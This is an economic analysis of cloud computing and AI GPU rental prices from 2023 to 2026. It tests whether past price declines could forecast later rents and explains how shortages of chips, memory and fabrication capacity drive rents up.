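Estimates for the United Kingdom show a steeper decline. Coyle and Nguyen (2018) built price indices for UK cloud services in *Cloud Computing and National Accounting*, and Coyle (2019) summarised the results in *Statistics for the Digital Age*. Amazon's computing prices fell 72 percent over 35 quarters before quality adjustment and 83 percent after it, or roughly 14 and 18 percent a year. The adjustment made no difference until 2014, when Amazon's newer machines began to offer more for the money. The 83 percent already includes the 72 percent, so multiplying the two would also count one trend twice.

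The British figures show prices falling about twice as fast as the American ones do, although both track the same company. The studies cover different places and periods, which may explain part of the gap. Neither study had data on how much customers bought of each type of machine. Byrne and colleagues had to give every listed price the same weight, so a rarely used machine at an outdated price counted as much as a popular one. Collecting complete data would be hard, since Coyle counted 144 products at Amazon alone in 2018.

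Official statistics didn't offer a better measure. Coyle and Nguyen (2020) argue in *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges for Measurement in Economics* that official price indices missed the fall in cloud prices.

### Cheaper chips, competition or thinner margins

The slow decline before 2014 is a problem for premise 2. It may partly reflect the processor being only a small part of what a cloud customer rents. In the American study's typical regression, 1 percent more memory raised the price of a machine by about 0.63 percent, and 1 percent more processor power raised it by only 0.21 percent. But this explains little of the early record, because memory was also getting much cheaper until 2011, while Amazon's index dropped only 15 percent from early 2009 to the end of that year. Either other costs, such as buildings and staff, made up most of the bill, or Amazon kept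 much of the saving.

Amazon's quality-adjusted prices fell 28 percent in the first quarter of 2014, which suggests that it had savings to pass on. Microsoft had just begun to post its own cloud prices, and Google did so later that year. Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon's cuts were partly a response to the new competition. But Amazon also replaced most of its machine types with much better ones at similar prices, so better hardware clearly contributed. These explanations fit together if years of cheaper components had widened Amazon's margin and competition then forced it to pass on the savings, but this is a guess without data on Amazon's costs.

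The cause of a price drop matters for a forecast because cheaper chips can lower rents year after year, while competition can lower them only until the owners' excess profit is gone. If a rent of $3.00 includes $1.00 of profit above user cost, competition can remove that dollar once. If user cost stays the same, a forecaster who projects the resulting 33 percent drop into later years would be assuming that owners will rent at a growing loss.

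Some providers do accept losses for a long time. *Appendix E Profitability analysis*, part of a British investigation of the cloud market, didn't calculate a return on capital for Google's cloud business because the returns would historically have been negative. According to the appendix, Google could have earned more than its cost of capital for at most 18 months. Part of the fall in cloud prices may therefore have come from a rich newcomer charging less than user cost to win customers, and a decline of that kind is a poor basis for a long-run trend.

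Discounts can be misleading in the same way. Byrne and colleagues tracked only on-demand prices, but Amazon charged less to customers who paid in advance or bought large volumes. The researchers suspect many customers moved to these cheaper terms as they gained experience. A customer's bill would fall faster than the index during such a move, then at the same rate afterward.

The cloud market in the mid-2010s is good evidence that fast growth in demand doesn't by itself raise rents. Revenue from web services grew 70 percent in 2015 and 55 percent in 2016, according to *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Over those two years, Amazon's quality-adjusted price for computing was flat and then dropped 13 percent. Providers could evidently add servers as fast as customers wanted them.

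### What has to be true for rents to follow

The record of ordinary cloud computing supports a weaker version of premise 2: over many years, competition leads providers to pass on at least part of their savings from better hardware, though often late and in large steps. GPU rents could follow chip prices more closely, because hardware makes up almost three-quarters of the yearly cost of Feng and Stiller's server. Whether they do depends on conditions in the rental market.

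Rental prices follow chip prices only if chip owners compete. If there is one large seller, or a few that watch one another's posted prices, rents can stay flat while costs fall, as Amazon's did for long periods.

For rental prices to follow chip prices, renters have to be able to switch chips. A customer who has committed to an old chip for three years gains nothing from a better one until the term ends, and Feng and Stiller cite Amazon's one- and three-year commitments as an example of how slowly prices adjust. Customers whose software runs only on one maker's chips may also be unable to use a cheaper chip from another maker.

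Above all, anyone who wants the new chip has to be able to buy it. In the earlier example, the old chip's rent falls to $1.20 only once there are enough new chips to serve everyone who would pay more than that. If the new chip is scarce, some customers still have to use the old one at $2.00 an hour, and the price of a unit of work stays at $0.50. The new chip does ten units an hour, so it can then rent for $5.00, although its user cost is only $3.00.

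## GPU rental prices from 2023 to 2026, and a test of extrapolation

AI chips have been scarce twice since 2023, and rents fell in between. The H100 has the best public record of this cycle. SemiAnalysis publishes a one-year contract price for the H100, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks it against actual deals, some of which it arranges. It also publishes a composite index, a weighted average of rental prices across the cloud market.

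| Period | Composite index | On-demand price | One-year contract | Midpoint of one-year range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 | $2.975 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
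| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.775 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 | $2.075 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

GPU rental prices on one-year contracts fell 43 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. By March 2026 they had returned to their spring 2024 level, reversing seventeen months of decline in five months. On-demand capacity sold out in February. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left.

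### Projecting the decline to March 2026

Suppose a forecaster in October 2025 knew the one-year prices up to that month and assumed they would keep falling at a constant rate. From the middle of the second half of 2023 to mid-October 2025 is 2.04 years. The yearly rate of decline, *r*, then follows from the two midpoints:

**1 − r = ($1.70 ÷ $2.975)^(1 ÷ 2.04) = 0.76**

So rents fell about 24 percent a year. Five more months at that rate give the forecast for March 2026:

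**$1.70 × 0.76^(5 ÷ 12) = $1.52**

The actual midpoint was $2.35, about 55 percent above the forecast. Even the bottom of the March range, $2.00, was almost a third above the forecast, so at least three-quarters of the surveyed prices exceeded it.

Other ways of choosing the rate don't help much. A regression line through all the observations from late 2023 to October 2025 gives a forecast of $1.51. The table below shows some alternatives, each starting from the October price of $1.70.

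| How the forecaster chooses the rate | Fall per year | Forecast for March 2026 | Actual price above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year rents since the second half of 2023 | 24% | $1.52 | 55% |
| One-year rents since the first half of 2023 | 21% | $1.54 | 52% |
| One-year rents since the fourth quarter of 2024 | 16% | $1.58 | 49% |
| Recent improvement in chips' price-performance | 33% | $1.44 | 63% |
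| No change | 0% | $1.70 | 38% |

Even if the forecast had assumed no change, the actual price would have been 38 percent above it. Most of the error therefore came from prices rising instead of falling, which no one could have predicted from an estimate of the past rate.

October 2025 was the lowest point in the series, so extrapolating from there makes the method look especially bad. A forecaster using data only through the fourth quarter of 2024 would have estimated a decline of 30 percent a year and predicted $1.45 for October 2025. The actual price was 17 percent higher, even though prices were still falling. The same forecaster would have predicted $1.25 for March 2026, and the actual price was 88 percent higher.

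H100 rents fell more slowly after hardware began to improve faster. Epoch AI estimated that chips' performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year, but rents fell at an annual rate of 31 percent from late 2023 to spring 2024 and about 20 percent from then until October 2025. Despite this mismatch in timing, the 24 percent rate would have looked like good evidence for premise 2 in October 2025, because it was close to the 25 to 33 percent a year by which hardware costs had fallen.

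Most of that early fall probably came from owners losing the scarcity premium they had earned during the first shortage; better chips can't explain it. Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* says that in October 2024 H100 rental prices were falling faster than those of earlier chips, which raised the suspicion at the time that a small bubble was bursting. If that suspicion was right, the forecaster's 24 percent partly measures a one-time drop from the end of a shortage.

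### Why the composite index shows a smaller miss

The same calculation with the composite index gives a decline of 34 percent a year and a forecast of $2.39 for March 2026. The index was $2.80, only 17 percent higher. The gap was small because the composite hardly reflected the shortage. It fell by four cents between October and March, while the midpoint for one-year contracts rose by 65 cents.

Part of the reason is how providers set on-demand prices. According to SemiAnalysis, they usually post a price and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, they first rent out more of their chips at the old price. Once all the chips are rented, nobody can rent at the posted price. The composite also gives more weight to hyperscalers, whose posted prices are high, than to neoclouds and marketplaces.

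SemiAnalysis then smooths the data. If a provider's price is missing for an hour, SemiAnalysis uses the last accepted price for a limited time. It also rejects implausibly large jumps and blends in each new contract survey gradually. These steps protect the index from errors and from providers that come and go, but they can also delay when a real jump in prices appears in the index.

The contract surveys can't have had much influence on the composite over these months, unless other prices fell. Even if the surveys had a weight of only 10 percent, the rise in one-year contract prices would have added more than six cents to the composite. An earlier SemiAnalysis table lists the same price history as the "Spot Selected Index", which also suggests that the figures mostly reflect short-term prices.

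The composite's steeper decline before October 2025, at a rate of 34 percent, combines a fall in contract rents with a shrinking premium for short-term access and hyperscalers. The composite was 2.2 times the midpoint for one-year contracts in late 2023, 1.7 times by October 2025 and 1.2 times by March 2026. A forecaster who projected its decline much further would soon have predicted that on-demand computing would cost less than a one-year commitment.

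### What the other indexes measure

The start-up Ornn publishes a compute price index that the press often cites. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports the two companies' claim that it is the first compute index based only on completed transactions. The index tracks spot prices, so it doesn't show what customers pay under multi-year contracts. Ornn also arranges short-term rentals for start-ups, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, so it earns money in the market it measures. So does SemiAnalysis, which helps AI companies find chips.

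Silicon Data (2025), which doesn't broker deals, launched a daily H100 index in May 2025. It used 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusted for differences between H100 configurations. Newcomer reports that the index has about 100 sources. It averaged $2.36 in June 2025, down from $3.06 some months earlier, according to AI CERTs, a training company. For the second quarter, SemiAnalysis' composite was $3.34 and its one-year midpoint was $1.95. All three series were falling, but the highest was 71 percent above the lowest.

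AIMultiple's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) uses only posted prices. It takes each provider's median price for a chip in a given month, then the median across providers, so a small neocloud counts as much as Amazon. Posted prices for the same chip can vary widely. In November 2026 an H200 cost $2.09 an hour at Beam and $13.78 at Microsoft, though the configurations weren't identical.

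Two newer price series focus on neoclouds. CF Benchmarks (2026) published the method for an H100 neocloud index in July and said that no transparent reference price was widely established yet. In December, S&P Global Energy began daily price assessments under its Platts brand. They cover on-demand and interruptible use of four Nvidia chips, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. Platts averages prices that neoclouds supply, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, and for now it covers only the spot market.

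### Why indexes disagree about the same chip

In mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of completed neocloud rentals, while the median of 36 posted prices was $3.53, 29 percent higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports both figures without naming the indexes, and warns that the figures use different data and time windows.

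Customers can bargain or choose the cheapest seller, so it makes sense that they pay less than the median posted price. The transaction index also gives large rentals more weight, and large customers tend to get better prices. But posted prices aren't always higher. In November, AIMultiple's median posted price for the H200 was $4.61, whereas Ornn's transaction price around the end of the month was $6.53, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

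Outdated listings are a likely reason for this reversal. A provider with no chips left has little reason to update its price, while customers who need chips immediately have to pay whatever the remaining sellers charge. AIMultiple could confirm availability for only 15 percent of B200 listings and 30 percent of H100 listings, although many sellers didn't state their stock. A forecaster therefore can't convert posted prices into transaction prices with a fixed discount.

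Changes in the sample can also move an index when no seller changes a price. AIMultiple's median for its newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group contains four chips, with November medians of $0.72, $2.92, $7.99 and $9.32, so $5.45 is the midpoint of the middle two and isn't close to the price of any chip in the group. The B200 and B300 were new to the market during this period, so much of the increase probably comes from adding expensive chips. The number of providers AIMultiple tracked also rose, from 69 in August to 75 in November.

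The indexes disagreed most in the first quarter of 2026. The midpoint for one-year H100 contracts rose 32 percent between January and March, while SemiAnalysis' composite was flat. Ornn's H100 price fell to about 23 percent below its January level at one point in the quarter, according to a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

Short-term and one-year rental prices can diverge, because a provider with idle chips may cut its short-term price to fill them while charging more for a one-year commitment. But SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out from February, and around the same time it heard of customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon. Ornn's B200 price in early March was $2.31 an hour. Ornn's index may have captured only a few deals for leftover capacity at that time, but this is a guess.

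The disagreement also matters for anyone who uses one series to predict another. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) writes that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. SemiAnalysis says that posted on-demand prices often change only after contract prices have moved. Both could be right in general, because posted prices are not the same as completed spot deals. But in early 2026, H100 contract rents were already rising while Ornn's H100 spot price was below its January level.

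### Prices to December 2026

SemiAnalysis' public table has no contract prices after April 2026. After that, the record is mainly scattered figures from Ornn and AIMultiple, often relayed by the press. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, appears in fewer reports than newer chips do.

| Date in 2026 | Index and type of price | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Ornn, spot | – | – | – | $2.31 |
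| April | SemiAnalysis, composite | – | – | – | $3.68 |
| Late April | Ornn, spot | – | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| August | AIMultiple, posted | – | $3.38 | $4.47 | $6.22 |
| Mid-October | Unnamed index, posted | – | $3.53 | – | – |
| 16 October | Unnamed index, neocloud transactions | – | $2.74 | – | – |
| 20 October | Ornn, spot | – | – | – | $8.77 |
| Early November | AIMultiple, posted | $1.94 | $3.92 | $4.61 | $7.99 |
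| Around the end of November | Ornn, transactions | – | – | $6.53 | – |
| 28 November | Unnamed source, "implied" price | – | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

Tunguz reports Ornn's spring prices for the B200, and the April H200 figure is calculated from the $1.80 gap he gives between the two chips. Akash Network (2026), a computing marketplace, reports AIMultiple's August medians. Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* gives the October B200 price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the prices for 28 November but doesn't identify the index they come from or define "implied".

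Trends are visible only when comparing rows from the same index. On Ornn's index, the B200's rental price on 20 October was 3.8 times its price in early March. AIMultiple's posted prices rose 28 percent for the B200, 16 percent for the H100 and 3 percent for the H200 between August and November.

Extrapolating the increase would have been no safer than extrapolating the earlier decline. Ornn's B200 price rose 114 percent in about six weeks in the spring. If it had kept rising at that pace, a B200 would have cost well over $50 an hour by 20 October, instead of $8.77. In April, Tunguz forecast only that the B200 price would stay above $5.00 through the summer.

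In October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a chart of Ornn's data. According to Asianet Newsable, the chart showed that rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. Rent for the A100, by then six years old, had also risen. The chart compared rents with straight-line depreciation, in which a chip loses a sixth of its original value each year, and every chip's rent was 9 to 143 percent above that line.

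The Russian article gives different increases from the same data: 143 percent for the H200, 111 percent for the B200, 54 percent for the H100 and 9 percent for the A100. The highest and lowest of these match the range for the gap above straight-line depreciation, so the article probably reports that gap as the rise in rents. Asianet Newsable's figures are safer to use.

Even these percentages don't fit well with Ornn's dollar prices. If $2.31 was about 23 percent below the B200's January price, that price was about $3.00, and a 120 percent increase gives $6.60 for October. The price on 20 October was a third higher than that. The chart may average prices over several weeks, or the dates may differ. Daily dollar values are a better basis for a forecast than values reconstructed from percentages in the news.

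Some rental prices fell in November. Ornn's B200 price dropped 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. EconoTimes reported that the B200 price then rose 4.7 percent in the week to 28 November. In early December, SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for two newer Blackwell chips, the B300 and GB300, had fallen 10 percent in November, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. One month of mixed movements is too little to establish a new trend, and a 10 percent fall would cancel only a small part of a rise as large as the B200's earlier one.

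### The fall that observers expected in 2025

Before late 2025, most observers expected H100 and H200 rents to fall steeply once Blackwell chips became common, according to SemiAnalysis. They were applying the rule that made the older chip's rent drop to $1.20 in the two-chip example. Financial analysts doubted that old chips would earn much for six years, so they criticised cloud companies that spread the cost of their chips over that period.

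Some investors shared this doubt in November 2025. a16z's *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from Andreessen Horowitz, names Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before 2008, among those who questioned whether customers would keep paying for older GPUs. In response, the newsletter says the A100 still seemed to be in demand, but notes that rental terms vary too much to compare prices easily.

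Blackwell briefly seemed to be lowering prices. When the B200 entered Ornn's index in September 2025, it cost clearly more than the H200, but by November growing supply had narrowed the gap to only 28 cents an hour. Renters who could use either chip then had good reason to choose the faster B200, which should have forced H200 owners to cut their prices.

Instead, demand for the H100 held firm in late 2025 and then outgrew supply. SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, with some committing to the chip until 2028. Buyers had already booked all the capacity coming online before August or September 2026. The B200 was too scarce to hold down rental prices for older chips, and by late April its rental price had more than doubled.

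The expectation was partly right about relative prices. The H100's rent rose much less than the B200's between January and October 2026 on Ornn's index, so the older chip became cheaper relative to the newer one. By 28 November, a B200 cost 3.2 times as much per hour as an H100, according to prices in EconoTimes. The H100 was therefore cheaper for any job on which the B200 was less than 3.2 times as fast.

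But the H200 is also older than the B200, and its rent rose even faster. It has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80, so newer models that need a lot of memory may explain the difference. By late November the H200 cost more than twice as much to rent as the H100, which a forecaster who treated "old chips" as a single group would have missed.

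## Why rents rise when supply cannot respond

In 2026 rents rose even on the A100, a six-year-old chip that owners had paid for long before. User cost can't explain the increase. Large numbers of new chips take a year or more to arrive, and until then renters bid against one another for the existing ones.

### The last renter sets the price

Suppose a market has 1,000 identical chips, each with a user cost of $2.00 an hour, and nobody can add more for a year. Four kinds of company want to rent them.

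| Renter | Most it would pay per hour | Chips wanted at first | After coding demand doubles | After coding demand triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | $9.00 | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Drug research | $6.00 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Customer support | $3.50 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Video generation | $2.00 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| **Rent** | | **$2.00** | **$3.50** | **$6.00** |
| **Scarcity rent** | | **$0.00** | **$1.50** | **$4.00** |

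At first, the three groups that would pay most rent 800 chips, and video companies rent the other 200. Video companies won't pay more than $2.00, so owners who charged more would have idle chips. When coding demand doubles, the first three groups want 1,100 chips, but only 1,000 exist. The renter willing to pay the least is now a support company, and the rent rises to $3.50 for everyone. Total demand has grown by 25% and the rent by 75%, while the owners' costs haven't changed.

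At $3.50, an extra chip earns $1.50 an hour more than it costs, so owners order more. Once 500 more chips arrive, video companies can rent again and the price returns to $2.00.

### How sensitive demand is to price

The size of the jump depends on how readily renters give up chips when rents rise. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant and the stock of chips is fixed, then:

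**new rent ÷ old rent = (chips wanted at the old rent ÷ chips available)^(1 ÷ elasticity)**

| Chips wanted ÷ chips available | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 1.5 | 5.1× | 2.3× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| 2.94 | 75× | 8.7× | 2.9× | 1.7× |

The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. A shortfall of 18 percent would produce that rise if the elasticity were 0.5, as would a shortfall of 8 percent if it were 0.25. To predict the rent, a forecaster would have had to predict demand to within a few percent.

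SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" because it thinks AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. At that return, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. But that is a typical return, and the rent depends on the renter who gains least, whose return may barely exceed the cost. SemiAnalysis also attributes much of the demand in early 2026 to image and video generation, where customers might leave sooner than programmers would.

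The seller's markup makes demand for chips less elastic than demand for tokens. If a task costs $0.50 in computing and sells for $1.00, doubling the rent adds $0.50 to the cost. A seller that keeps its $0.50 profit per task then charges $1.50, so the user's price rises 50 percent when the rent rises 100 percent.

### How many tokens the world can produce

The last row of the table shows that the ratio of demand to capacity would rise 2.94-fold in one year if demand for tokens grew tenfold and capacity grew 3.4-fold, the rates Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. Whether that causes a shortage depends on how much spare capacity there is at the start.

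Epoch AI calculated what would happen if the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were all used to serve the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

| Tokens per request | Tokens per reply | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

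For comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. The chips could have handled that volume if requests were short or medium in length. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's software engineers would use 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if all those who work with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Demand from long programming sessions could therefore already exceed capacity.

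With requests of 25,000 tokens, spare capacity would run out at the two growth rates in under five months if demand starts at 4 billion tokens a second, or in a little over three years if it starts at 200 million. A shortage is likely on these numbers, but its timing is very uncertain. Epoch AI also doesn't know how large the models behind current demand are, and smaller models would need far fewer chips.

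### What holds supply back

Memory was the most visible limit in 2026. AI servers need large amounts of DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, including a stacked version called HBM that sits next to the processor. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM to be four and five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. In November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman guessed that DRAM prices had risen five- to sevenfold but said he didn't know the exact figure, according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026).

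The market researcher TrendForce expects the increases to shrink. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports its forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices will rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the third and fourth. Together, the 2027 increases would leave prices at the end of that year 8 to 31 percent above their level at the end of 2026. TrendForce expects contract prices to fall from the first quarter of 2028, or one quarter sooner in its pessimistic case.

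Manufacturers disagree with TrendForce's forecast. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, and Micron expects a tighter market in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that manufacturers gain bargaining power by predicting a shortage, and that their forecasts include HBM while TrendForce's doesn't. TrendForce's forecast is also more recent and reflects a review that buyers began of their orders in the fourth quarter.

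Long-term agreements slow the adjustment further. Price limits in these contracts cover almost half of the DRAM that customers buy, according to Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. The agreements protect large buyers and leave less DRAM for everyone else. In September, Han (2026) expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as suppliers signed more of these agreements (*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*).

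Processors depend on advanced wafers, mostly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. By one estimate, AI chips take 60 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 process and will take 86 percent by the end of 2027. AI companies have grown quickly by outbidding makers of phones and computers for this capacity, but taking all of it would give them only 1.67 times what they have now. Growth beyond that requires new factories, which need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on a wafer and may be in short supply until at least 2030.

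Finished chips also need packaging, which connects and encloses them for use. Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* lists packaging and testing among the reasons server memory would stay scarce through the end of 2026. When one shortage eases, another may limit supply. Altman said that memory, server assembly, data centres and various minor components had each held OpenAI back at different times.

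Unlike the other limits, a power shortage could keep rents high while hardware prices fall. TrendForce thinks that power shortages and stricter American policy could slow data-centre construction in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. Fewer data centres would mean fewer server orders and cheaper memory, but also less new competition for chips already plugged in.

The availability of finance can change within months. Fakti.bg reports that the neocloud CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to invest $37 to $39 billion over the year, and that the net debt of its competitor IREN rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion. TrendForce thinks Nvidia may lend less to neoclouds. If lenders reduce their lending, these companies can't order as many chips, even when rents would cover the cost.

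### How dearer hardware raises user cost

Rents rose partly because hardware costs rose. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, cost about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025, $13,250 earlier in 2026 and then $16,000, according to The New Indian Express. That is an 87 percent rise. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by much more than the cost of their parts had risen, to protect their margins. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled projects, which tightened the rental market further.

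At 70 percent use and with level payments, Feng and Stiller's eight-GPU server has to earn $2.43 per GPU-hour to cover its user cost. If the hardware cost 20 percent more, the figure would be $2.83. If it cost 87 percent more, matching the increase for the workstation GPU, the figure would be $4.18. User cost rises by a smaller percentage than the hardware price because hosting costs stay the same.

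Owners who bought before the increase don't pay these costs, but they compete with companies that do, so they can charge more too. CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, bought much of its fleet at the old prices. Its founder says customers get the benefit, but he expects GPU rental prices in India to rise 15 to 20 percent over the next 12 to 18 months.

Higher spending on data centres is a poor measure of new supply. TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that capital spending by the large cloud companies would rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. At those rates, if the companies spent $100 in 2025, they would spend $105 on everything except memory in 2026, but only $95 in 2027. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for 2027 memory revenue, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元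 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026), so spending on everything else may fall less.

When memory is scarce, its makers charge far more than it costs to produce. Cloud companies pay this scarcity rent on every new server, and it makes up much of what they record as cost. This part of a server's user cost can disappear when memory supply catches up, even if chip technology hasn't improved.

### The argument for a tenfold rise

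Some people expect rents to rise much further, by a factor of ten or more. Their argument starts from the growth of supply. Better chips multiply the world's AI computing power by about 1.4 a year, new factories by 1.2, and production capacity taken from other devices by 1.8:

**1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 = 3.02**

This is a little below Epoch AI's 3.4. The last factor can't continue for long, because AI already uses most N3 capacity. Without it, supply would grow only 1.68-fold a year.

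Next comes revenue. Suppose a model company's revenue grows tenfold in a year while its computing triples. Its gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers. If it uses the same proportion of its chips to serve customers as before, then:

**change in price of computing = (revenue growth ÷ computing growth) × (1 − new margin) ÷ (1 − old margin)**

If the margin stays at 80 percent, the company spends 3.3 times as much on each unit of computing. Two such years would raise the price elevenfold. The price would stay flat only if the margin reached 94 percent in the first year, and competitors would probably undercut a company that kept so much. The company could also move chips from training to serving customers, but if half its chips already serve customers, moving the rest would only double that number and leave none to train new models.

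The weak point is the assumption that revenue will keep growing tenfold a year. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion, so such growth has happened. But a company with revenue of $100 billion would need $1 trillion a year later to keep up that pace, and customers may not find that much more to pay for.

Rents might rise because better models generate more revenue from the same chip. If a system as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100 equivalent, it would do work for which employers now pay more than $250,000 a year. In a chip shortage, model companies would bid up the rent towards that amount.

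### Testing the $250,000 chip

$250,000 spread over the 8,760 hours in a year is $28.54 an hour, about ten to twelve times recent H100 rents. The H100 rented for $2.40 an hour on one-year contracts in April 2026, and one source put it at $2.95 in late November.

It is conservative in one respect. An engineer works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so a chip running day and night at the same speed would do the work of more than four engineers. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for GPT-5 comes to about 15 per H100 equivalent, though only for tasks the model can do.

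But the chip's owner wouldn't collect the whole amount. A customer has little reason to replace a $250,000 engineer with a $250,000 AI system. If the customer pays half as much and the model company keeps half of that, the owner gets $62,500 a year, or $7.13 an hour, which is 2.4 times the November rent. Competition for scarce chips would shift some of the customer's and model company's shares to the owner, so the rent could be anywhere between $7.13 an hour and the whole amount.

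The larger difficulty is that the renter with the least valuable use for a chip sets the price. The world has about 30 million software engineers, according to Epoch AI. If the stock of chips grew 3.4-fold a year, the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips of late 2025 would become the equivalent of 39 million in two years, each faster than an H100. If each replaced one engineer, there would be more chips than engineers, and the remaining chips would have to do less valuable work.

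One reply is that the amount of work isn't fixed. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because skilled workers also create work for one another. This is a good reason not to expect the value of software engineering to collapse, but it is less convincing for a workforce that doubles in two years, before companies have time to reorganise. Some of the new work would also have to wait for physical processes that software can't speed up, such as patients responding to a drug in a clinical trial.

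A rent of $28.54 is possible for the most valuable uses of a chip, but it would become the market rent only if those uses took up the entire supply. Until then, a smaller multiple of today's rents is more plausible, because some of the chips would still be rented for lower-value uses such as video generation.

### Why a glut could follow

Shortages encourage manufacturers to invest in new capacity, which ends the shortage. TrendForce expects the supply of DRAM to grow markedly through 2028 as manufacturers open new capacity. Prices could fall sooner for NAND flash, a type of storage chip that SemiAnalysis listed among the scarce parts at the start of 2026. TrendForce forecast that NAND flash prices would rise 15 to 20 percent in the last quarter of 2026, but expects them to be flat or down 5 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and to begin a general decline in the second.

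Processor supply is also broadening. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects shipments of Google's TPU chips to rise from 8 or 9 million in 2027 to between 16 and 18 million in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which Semafor describes as a way to lower the cost of serving its models.

Many of these plans depend on the same few customers. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in November 2026 that many chipmakers were "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". He still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run, but doubted that supply would match it in the short run. According to 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), he explained that for a long time there was essentially one chip supplier, so anyone planning production could ask companies like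 OpenAI what they expected to need.

Several suppliers can count the same demand in their plans. Suppose two AI companies will need a combined 10 million chips, and three chipmakers each expect to sell them 6 million. The chipmakers reserve wafers and memory for 18 million. At first this makes the shortage look worse than it is, because orders for parts exceed real demand. When the chips arrive, 8 million have no buyer at the expected price.

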